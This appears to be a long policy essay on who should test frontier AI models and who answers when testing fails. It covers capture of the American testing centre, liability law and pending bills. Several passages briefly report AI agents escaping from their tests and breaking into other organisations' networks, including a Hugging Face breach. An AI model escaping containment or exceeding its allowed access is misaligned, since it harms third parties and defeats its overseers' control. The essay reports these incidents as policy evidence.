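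A compulsory fee that Congress sets and a public body spends carries a fairly low risk of capture, especially if companies have no say over performance goals. Voluntary payments are riskier because a company can stop them. The risk is greatest where the company chooses and pays its own auditor, as polluting factories did in Gujarat.

### Access, information and standards

A company can put pressure on a testing body without paying it. Under agreements that NIST (2026) announced in May, developers often give the American centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements are voluntary, so an official who expects a company to withdraw over a harsh report may soften the report before the company sees it.

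A testing body that relies on developers for access to their models has a reason to publish most about the developers whose cooperation it needs least. Anyone can download many Chinese models, so testers can criticise one of them without risking their access. Developers can use access to put strong pressure on UK AISI and outside evaluators such as METR. They have much less power over the EU AI Office, which can demand a model by law.

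In the United States, the government can also put pressure on AI companies. According to a Politico report relayed by PYMNTS, industry representatives said they were reluctant to press the White House about its plans because they feared export controls. An adviser to several large developers described them as "walking on eggshells". A company in that position is unlikely to cut off government testers lightly, even though its agreement allows it to.

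Officials depend most on companies' information under firm-led testing, where they may see only a summary of tests they neither designed nor ran. Government testers at least produce some evidence of their own, but they still rely on the developer to tell them about incidents they did not observe.

Companies can also bend testing by shaping its standards. Under the White House accord, each company writes its own minimum standards, so it has little need to influence standards written by others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reviewed a draft of the government's testing framework in late July and submitted edits, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico. A White House official said the administration was consulting many more companies than those three.

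Consultation is normal, and engineers at those companies could probably point out mistakes in a draft. But when an American agency makes a formal rule, it usually publishes the proposal and the comments, so anyone can see who asked for what. The administration has kept this framework secret. ARI (2026) and other groups warned in a letter to the White House that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

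Two Democratic senators have since asked about the industry's influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the draft and the final text, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' edits weakened the framework, fixed its errors or made no difference.

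*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The study is useful for deciding where to look for capture, but it records what experts believe and doesn't measure whether any policy changed.

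### Who ran the American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director of the American centre on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. The White House removed him because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot in *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). But the Commerce Department said it had decided against Burns while he was still completing the formalities and had chosen Chris Fall instead, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

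Hostility to Anthropic seems to explain the exclusion of a former Anthropic researcher better than concern about capture does. Stopping such a researcher from judging Anthropic's models is defensible, but the same rule would apply to every company, and Christiano was still at the centre in July despite having worked at OpenAI. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration over military use of its models.

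Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but it still hadn't named one in November. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, suggested in a letter to the commerce secretary that the White House had removed Fall as well as Burns. Khanna (2026) cites press reports, but neither side has published anything that would settle the matter.

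While Fall was director, the centre had little say in the government's biggest decision about a model. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the June export-control order, and that Fall was briefed on what the model could do. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. Officials can limit a tester's influence by ignoring its findings, without having to alter them.

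### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new executive order. Officials were worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

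Members of both parties objected. In a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible (U.S. Senate, 2026). In August, Khanna asked the commerce secretary what justified blocking the reports.

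The halt was only partial. NIST's list of publications shows that the centre went on releasing model assessments and draft guidance, so ABC News' report that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The centre published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and, six days later, a joint study with the UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An assessment of GLM-5.3 followed.

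All three of those models are Chinese. The centre had also published mainly on Chinese models in the year before the order, and the joint pre-release test on NIST's list dates from the Biden administration. So the order may have done more to prevent new reports on American models than to end an existing series of them.

The Kimi K3 study also weakens the security argument for keeping test results secret. The testers used "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that UK AISI had used on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. There are good reasons to keep attack methods secret, but they don't usually apply to scores. Publishing these scores shows the public that American models are very good at hacking and gives attackers no instructions.

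According to Khanna, the centre's latest reports also left out whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which the administration's AI Action Plan had told it to study. The main findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, safeguards and security, but not propaganda. American developers are unlikely to have asked for the omission, because they benefit when a Chinese rival looks like a party mouthpiece. If someone ordered it, the motive was probably political, but the centre may simply have given priority to hacking.

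### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters, citing The Information. That was around the time Burns was removed, and before Cairncross helped to order the pause in reports.

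A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made. The June episode supports this, since testing a model isn't much use if the centre then has little influence over what happens to it. British experience does too. Transformer counts UK AISI's government ties among the reasons for its influence, and notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Supporters of the American move also hope it will bring more money, though ABC News was still reporting the old budget in November.

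Closeness to a head of government isn't a fault in itself. An elected government should be able to tell its testers which dangers to study and decide what to do about the results, but it shouldn't decide what the results are. UK AISI is close to the prime minister's office but regularly publishes findings about named models, including those of companies whose cooperation it needs. Outsiders could notice if it suddenly stopped publishing about one of these companies. They couldn't notice a similar change at the American centre, because it publishes so little about American models.

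Carpenter and Moss's test helps to separate political control from capture by industry.

| What happened | Who probably gained | Public evidence that AI companies caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Burns lost his job after four days | Anthropic's opponents in the administration | None |
| Officials paused reports on models | Developers with something to hide, and officials who wanted control of the subject | None, and OpenAI had just asked for a stronger centre |
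| Reports left out Chinese propaganda | Chinese developers | None |
| The testing framework stayed secret | The large developers that saw the draft | Three companies edited it, with unknown effect |
| Senior staff began to answer to the White House | The president's advisers | None |

There is a strong case that politicians control testing, but mostly only suspicion that industry has captured it. Political control can make capture easier, however. To soften an independent centre's findings, a company has to win over many testers, but if the centre is run from the White House, it may need to win over only one adviser. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the administration's susceptibility to outside interests already undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI.

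### Rules that might help

Cooling-off periods are the usual answer to the movement of staff from government to industry. American law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, and bars any official for life from representing a company on a specific matter he handled in government. Neither rule stops him from taking a job at the company. A one-year ban on joining any AI company would be stricter, but it would deter many recruits to a testing body, especially the engineers whom governments hope to borrow for short periods. Someone who planned to serve two years on government pay would have to go three years without an AI company's salary, an increase of half. For someone who planned to serve ten years, the increase would be only a tenth.

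A cheaper option would be to keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and to make testers step aside from a company's case as soon as they discuss a job with it. The patent study suggests that the second rule matters more, because examiners were most generous when firms were hiring. But that rule would miss testers who only hope for an offer, and a small centre might have only one virologist, with nobody to take over if that person steps aside.

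Congress could do more by requiring the centre to publish a summary of every finished evaluation within, say, 90 days, and to give a congressional committee the full version along with a reason for anything left out of the summary. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret from the public, but they couldn't withhold a whole report without the committee knowing. Public findings would also give testers a reason to build a reputation for toughness. However, developers might stop volunteering their models if every bad result became public, so the duty to publish would work best alongside a legal right of access to the models.

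One director lasted four days, but giving the job a fixed term would offer only limited protection in the United States. FBI directors have ten-year terms, and President Trump dismissed one in 2017 anyway. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of a consumer finance agency from dismissal at will. A testing centre has less power than that agency, so the courts might treat its director differently, but Congress couldn't count on it. Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would at least make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of, though this would protect the centre more than its director.

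Having several testers helps because someone who wants to hide a finding has to silence all of them. If each of three bodies has a 30% chance of keeping quiet about a serious flaw, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three keep quiet is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

In practice, U.S. government, British government and outside evaluators aren't independent, because one company can refuse access to all three. The White House's September request to hold new models back from the British also meant that a single office could delay both governments' results. The outside evaluators mostly depend on the same few developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now produce the safety tests themselves or choose who does. In an August letter published by the U.S. Senate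 (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in its benchmarking.

Extra testers are most valuable when they depend on different people. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model without the developer's consent, and its budget doesn't come from the US government. European politicians could still pressure it, perhaps to protect a European developer or avoid a trade dispute, but their reasons would differ from the White House's, and they would probably want to hide different things.

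## Who answers when testing or mitigation fails

Using several testers who depend on different people makes it harder to hide a finding, but it can also make it harder to say who is to blame for a danger they all missed. A hypothetical failure shows how much the blame depends on how the testing is arranged.

In a hypothetical case, a new model scores just below the danger threshold on a hacking test. Three months after its release, a criminal gang uses it to shut down the computers of 40 hospitals for nine days. Eleven patients die and the hospitals lose $600 million. Investigators discover that the testers stopped each attempt after 10 million tokens. UK AISI allowed 100 million when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, and an attempt of that length would have revealed the new model's hacking ability.

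### One failure under three regimes

Suppose government staff ran the test and told the company they had found nothing alarming. In the United States, the testing centre's director would have to explain the failure to the commerce secretary, and both would have to explain it to Congress. The department's inspector general could investigate, as the transport department's did after the 737 MAX crashes. In Britain, the responsible minister would answer to Parliament. All of them could get the test logs, although the public might see very little if the test was classified. Officials could lose their jobs and the centre could lose some of its budget, but the hospitals would probably get nothing from the government. The company would still have to defend its decision to release the model, and it would have a fairly good defence because the government's experts had missed the problem too.

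If the company ran the same test voluntarily, its testers would answer to their managers and perhaps to a board committee, and the board answers to shareholders. The White House accord says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), but names nobody outside the company who can punish a failure. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, doubted on the Senate floor that companies heading for enormous stock market launches would put safety ahead of their share price. The public would know only what the company chose to publish, until someone sued and a court ordered it to hand over documents.

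A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If the company had advertised tests of 100 million tokens and run 10 million, the FTC would have a case. A first offence usually leads to an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 privacy order. This approach punishes broken promises, so it is weak against companies that promise little.

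If the law required the company to test, the company would have to explain itself to a regulator that could demand its records. In the European Union, the regulator could also fine the company or take the model off the market. The fine would go to the public budget, so the hospitals and the patients' families would still have to sue for compensation.

| Who tested the model | Who has to explain, and to whom | Evidence | Likely consequence |
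|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Officials, to ministers and legislators | Full test logs, possibly secret | Lost jobs or budget, and rarely any compensation |
| The company, voluntarily | Managers, to the board and shareholders | What the company publishes, or what a court makes it disclose | Lost customers, lawsuits, and action over broken promises |
| The company, under a legal duty | The company, to a regulator | Records that the regulator can demand | Fines or limits on the model, as well as lawsuits |

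The legal duty makes responsibility clearest, provided the regulator can understand the records. People harmed by a bad government test have very little recourse against the officials responsible, even though officials seem more accountable than a private company because they work for the public.

### Suing the government over a bad test

Americans can sue the federal government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets them sue over government employees' carelessness, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and that exclusion covers a lot of inspection work.

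*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707. The plaintiffs argued that the aviation regulator should not have certified the aircraft, because its waste bin broke the fire safety rules. The regulator had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs couldn't sue over the limited checks, because deciding how much to check was a policy choice.

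Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the court let a family sue after a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine. The family said officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data the rules required. Officials have discretion over how they do many things, but not over whether to complete a compulsory step.

The hospitals' case looks much more like *Varig*. No rule set how many tokens the testers had to allow, so the limit of 10 million was a matter of judgement. If Congress had required 100 million, the hospitals might have been able to sue. But a number written into law in 2026 would probably be out of date by 2028, and testers who feared lawsuits might stick to the required test instead of inventing a better one.

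Two other exclusions would make the hospitals' case harder. The act bars claims based on misrepresentation, and in 1961 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to home buyers who had overpaid after relying on a careless federal appraisal. A hospital that bought the model because officials had called it safe would face a similar problem. The act also bars claims that arise abroad, so an Australian hospital couldn't use it.

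English courts are reluctant to hold public inspectors liable too. In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), a man whose light aircraft crashed after an official inspection sued and lost, because the inspections were meant to protect the public from careless owners, not the owners themselves. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger hurt in a home-built plane could sue the private association and the inspector who had passed it as fit to fly. An outside evaluator that certifies a model may therefore face a legal risk that a government tester doesn't.

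English law generally distinguishes between making things worse and failing to prevent a harm that someone else causes, and a testing body is more likely to be liable for the first. UK AISI would usually be protected if it missed a danger. It might not have been protected if the agents that attacked real people during one of its hacking tests had done any damage.

It makes sense to protect inspectors from liability, because officials who had to pay for every danger they missed might refuse to clear anything. A successful lawsuit also wouldn't do much to discipline the American centre, because a general Treasury fund pays most judgments against the government. Taxpayers would cover the $600 million, and the centre's $10 million budget would be unaffected. Political pressure, inspectors general and published findings probably do more to keep government testers careful, though the American centre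 publishes few findings about American models.

### Whether official approval protects the company

If the hospitals can't sue the government, they will sue the developer. The developer will want to argue that the government approved its model. Whether that defense works depends on what Congress has written into law and how thorough the official review was. The clearest American cases concern medicine.

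*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter under its strictest review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. The Supreme Court held that the patient couldn't sue under state law over the design and labelling that the agency had approved. In an earlier case about a failed pacemaker, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let the lawsuit go ahead. The agency had allowed the pacemaker onto the market because it resembled an older device. This kind of review took an average of 20 hours.

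A clause in the federal law on medical devices bars states from imposing requirements that differ from the federal ones, and the US Supreme Court has read "requirements" to include the standards that juries apply in lawsuits. The federal law on prescription drugs has no such clause. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court upheld damages for a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's warning label.

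Current government testing of AI models gives developers no comparable protection from lawsuits. Developers take part voluntarily, officials do not approve the models, and Congress has not passed a provision blocking lawsuits. A developer could still tell a jury that government experts had examined its model, which might persuade jurors that the developer had taken reasonable care.

A licensing law could change that by leaving the hospitals with no one to sue. If Congress required government approval and blocked lawsuits over approved models, the hospitals could not sue the developer once its model was approved. They also could not sue the government, because its testers had used their judgement. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that approval is no defence.

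Aviation already works roughly that way. The FAA's certificate did not protect Boeing from claims by the families of those who died in the 737 MAX crashes, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families from the second crash. In January of that year, it had also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA about the MCAS software. The charge did not cover the software's design. Delegation thus left the company answerable for what it told its regulator, but prosecutors charged only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

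Following the industry's own rules offers even less protection than official approval. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court found the owner at fault because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that met every standard under the White House accord could be found at fault for the same reason.

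A revised EU directive on product liability will make it easier to sue over software. It treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive protects individuals, so the patients' families could use it but the hospitals could not.

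### When everyone checked a part

Real testing usually involves several parties. In the hospital case, the company might have designed the test, a government team might have run it, and an outside auditor might have confirmed that the safeguards worked. The company would then blame the government for stopping the test too early. The government would reply that it used the company's method, and the auditor would say that nobody had asked it to assess hacking skill.

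American lawyers call one version of this the "empty chair" defence, in which a company blames someone who isn't in court. It can cost victims a lot of money. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the blame for the $600 million loss on the developer, 30% on the government and 10% on an auditor with $5 million of insurance and little else. In a state where each party owes only its own share, the developer pays $360 million and the auditor $5 million. The government is immune, so the hospitals recover $365 million, or 61% of their loss. In a state where any liable party can be made to pay the whole amount, the developer has to cover the rest.

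In some states, the jury could also assign the criminal gang a share of the blame, which would further reduce what the hospitals recover. If the gang were assigned half, the developer's share would fall to 30% and the hospitals would recover about $185 million. The developer might also argue that it owed nothing because criminals had caused the harm. That argument is strongest when nobody could have foreseen the crime, and it is hard for a company to make if its own safety framework lists hacking as a danger.

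A test report that warns of a danger helps the company fix it, but it also helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the testers to write less down. A legal duty to test and keep records removes much of this problem, because the company can no longer protect itself by skipping tests or leaving results unrecorded.

The simplest way to keep responsibility clear is to hold the developer liable for the whole harm, no matter who else checked the model, and let it recover money from a careless auditor afterwards. The developer decides to release the model and profits from it. This rule also lets a government add testers without weakening victims' claims.

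### Laws that leave the testing to companies

The EU, California and New York all make developers do the testing and mitigation, and leave enforcement to public authorities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ much more on which companies, models and harms they cover, and on whether an outsider has to check the developers' work.

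The EU's AI Act sets the strictest duties of the three. A developer of one of the most capable models has to test it by methods that reflect the state of the art, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. In the hospital case, a regulator could argue that a limit of 10 million tokens fell short of the state of the art when other testers were using ten times as many.

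The European Commission can ask a developer for documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing to provide information or access, or for breaching its main duties. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce any fine.

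California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

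SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework legally binding, but the company still writes the framework. If the framework in the hospital case allowed tests to stop at 10 million tokens, the company would have done what it promised and probably broken no California law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

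The company might not have to report the hospital attack in either state. CSIS finds that the American state bills define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack, with eleven deaths and $600 million in damage, falls below those thresholds. The EU's rules also cover smaller harms. A developer that follows the Code of Practice has ten days to report a death once it knows its model was involved.

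The federal draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do in one respect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the incident need not cause actual harm. That is sensible, because a regulator can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster.

CSIS reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both required outside checks at one stage, but legislators removed the requirement. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since approved a law, S.B. 315, that requires one.

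The size of the fine also matters. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue. In the earlier invented example, another month of testing cost a company $105 million and was worth only $20 million to it, so the company would wait only if skipping the month carried an expected penalty of more than $85 million. A $1 million fine is too small even if the company is certain to pay it, but a $1.5 billion fine is large enough if the chance of paying it is above about 6% (85/1,500).

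### What it takes to check a company's paperwork

A regulator that reads test reports needs far fewer people than one that runs tests. Suppose that eight developers each submit one framework, four summaries of internal risk and five model reports a year, which makes 80 documents. If two people spend two weeks on each, the work takes 320 weeks, or about seven full-time staff. At the $454,000 per person implied by the Institute for Progress's budget, they would cost about $3.2 million a year. (The workload is invented, but it would have to be several times larger before reading cost as much as testing.)

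Those seven people would need unusual skills. A lawyer could check that the hospital model's report contained every section the law required, but someone who had run hacking tests would notice the limit of 10 million tokens and ask for a longer run. Whoever reviewed the report would also want to know whether the company had tested the version it released, whether it had switched off the safeguards, and how many attempts went into each score. An AI regulator with no testers could easily fall into the FAA inspectors' habit of reporting paperwork errors.

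A regulator also can't detect a false report just by reading it if the report is internally consistent. It therefore needs a few people who can rerun a test, and it should choose which test after the company has submitted its results. It needs investigators to go through transcripts and interview staff, and lawyers to defend a fine against a company with a much larger legal budget. A body of perhaps 20 or 30 people could do all this for a small industry, though it would have to hire outside experts for subjects such as virology. The Commission's power to appoint independent experts is useful for that reason.

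In California, the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports, and the attorney general brings the cases. This division may cause trouble, since neither is an obvious place for people who can judge the quality of a model evaluation. New York's dedicated office has a better chance of building that expertise if the state funds it.

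### Bills for compulsory federal testing

Congress has been considering whether to make developers hand their models to federal testers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs laboratories with the clearances and computers for classified work. Developers that released an advanced model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

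Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026 and a shorter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, in September.

| | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Secure AI Development Act | AI Risk Management and Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | The Department of Energy | The National Security Agency | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
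| Access before release | Required, with no fixed period | At least 21 days | At least 45 days |
| What else developers must do | Supply the information the programme asks for | Register the model | Have a safety plan and meet the board's standards |

Under the Secure AI Development Act, developers would have to supply a model's weights and the software needed to run it, but wouldn't need approval to release it, according to King & Spalding. The agency would only share guidance for "voluntary vendor actions". A developer that withheld access could be penalized at least $100,000 a day after a seven-day warning, while the model stayed on sale without that guidance. The bill doesn't settle what happens if the agency hasn't finished after 21 days, or if the company disputes the result.

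In the hospital case, the agency might have found the skill and told the company, which could legally have released the model anyway. The warning would be very strong evidence in a later lawsuit, but it might well be classified, and the hospitals might never learn of it.

The bill would also create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, based on aviation's, according to Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). In aviation, pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise an honest mistake that a pilot reported promptly. This produces a lot of useful information but reduces accountability somewhat, which makes sense for small errors and near misses but would be much harder to justify for an attack that killed eleven people.

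Warner's September bill went further on access and standards. It would give testers 45 days, enough time to design new methods. Charnock and colleagues think testers can rarely do that in three weeks or less. Developers would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, he said the bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted a federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said Congress must not legislate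 "hastily or in a closed manner".

The worry about concentrated power is reasonable. The Commerce Department interrupted Anthropic's models in June without a judge or a published standard, and a board inside the same department might be open to the same political pressure. A right to appeal to a court would help, although judges would need expert advice and a company might wait months for a decision. The worry is a better reason to amend the bill than to reject compulsory testing, because a court can review a decision only after somebody has tested the model.

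Cruz also had a point about haste, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that didn't yet have a number, without a recorded vote. But Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been available for a year. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz had himself cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

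Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan describes a draft that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and let developers challenge a block in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. They disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

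That disagreement has continued past the autumn. On the morning of Cruz's objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November elections. Belmore (2026) quotes no new Republican supporter for Warner's version in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Hawley did argue in The Washington Post for mandatory testing on national security grounds, and earlier in September he and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

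By 4 December Congress had not passed any of the three newer bills before it. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a law passed in January 2027 wouldn't fully apply until July 2028. The act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which conflicts with one of Cruz's main demands.

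Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next one, so Cruz would presumably lose his committee chairmanship. He could still block another request for unanimous consent, and a bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

According to King & Spalding, some leading AI companies have instead proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and the treasury secretary has discussed it with them. That authority is a private organisation, supervised by a government regulator, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. It has power because nearly all brokers that deal with the public have to join. American courts also protect it from lawsuits over its regulatory work. An AI version could combine private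 control with much of a government's immunity, so Congress would need to give a public regulator the power to overrule it.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Regulators have started using existing laws. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

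The investigation shows that companies are still subject to the law even while the White House is asking them to police themselves. But consumer protection law fits some of the incidents poorly. When an agent breaks into another organisation's network, the victim may never have bought anything from the developer or read its promises. The commission can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive, but it must show that they cause substantial injury to consumers.

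Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped from tests, and the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from the 4th. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

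The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Act would apply to the invented hospital attack, which involved a released model, but might not apply to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that the Act makes developers assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. It would be strange if a law about dangerous models stopped applying when a model escaped from its test, but the exemption's wording gives the companies a serious argument.

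The lawsuit that followed the Hugging Face breach may settle other questions. In some ways, a victim of an escaped agent has a simpler case than the hospitals would, because no criminal gang is involved. The developer chose the test, built the test environment and ran the model. The main American law against hacking punishes intentional access, which is hard to prove when no person told the agent to break in. Ordinary negligence is probably the better claim, and a court would ask what precautions a careful developer would have taken.

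Staff warnings and executives' emails about faster testing, like those The New York Times described at OpenAI, could become important evidence in such a case. A court can order a company to produce them, which no outside evaluator can do under its current agreements. But the breach happened only in July, and American civil cases often take years. By the time a court decides what a careful developer should have done in the summer of 2026, developers will probably be testing much more capable models.

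## Which tasks to keep in government and which to assign to firms

A court or a minister can hold someone responsible for missing a danger only if it was their job to look for it. Two groups of researchers have proposed methods for assigning these jobs. Stein and colleagues based theirs on how other industries divide up audits. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, started from the AI tests and asked who could write each one.

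### What nine industries do

Stein and colleagues compared nine audits, which cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. Public bodies do more of the work when an audit is "critical", which depends on how badly the product could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies also do more in industries with few companies, probably because there are fewer audits to do.

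Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 to 3 on these factors and a few others, such as how rare the auditors' skills are, and averaged the ratings. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43. Accounting and radio devices scored lowest at 1.43. AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might need only slightly more public involvement than credit ratings (1.5), or more than nuclear cybersecurity. A government therefore can't use the comparison to judge how dangerous AI is. The higher end looks more plausible since models under test broke into other organisations' networks in 2026.

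Their method for choosing an auditor has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. The company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the test is standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could get them most efficiently. Private auditors make more sense when there are many audits and little secret information.
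3. Pick the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internals and involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could check companies' governance and security, and run simple benchmarks.

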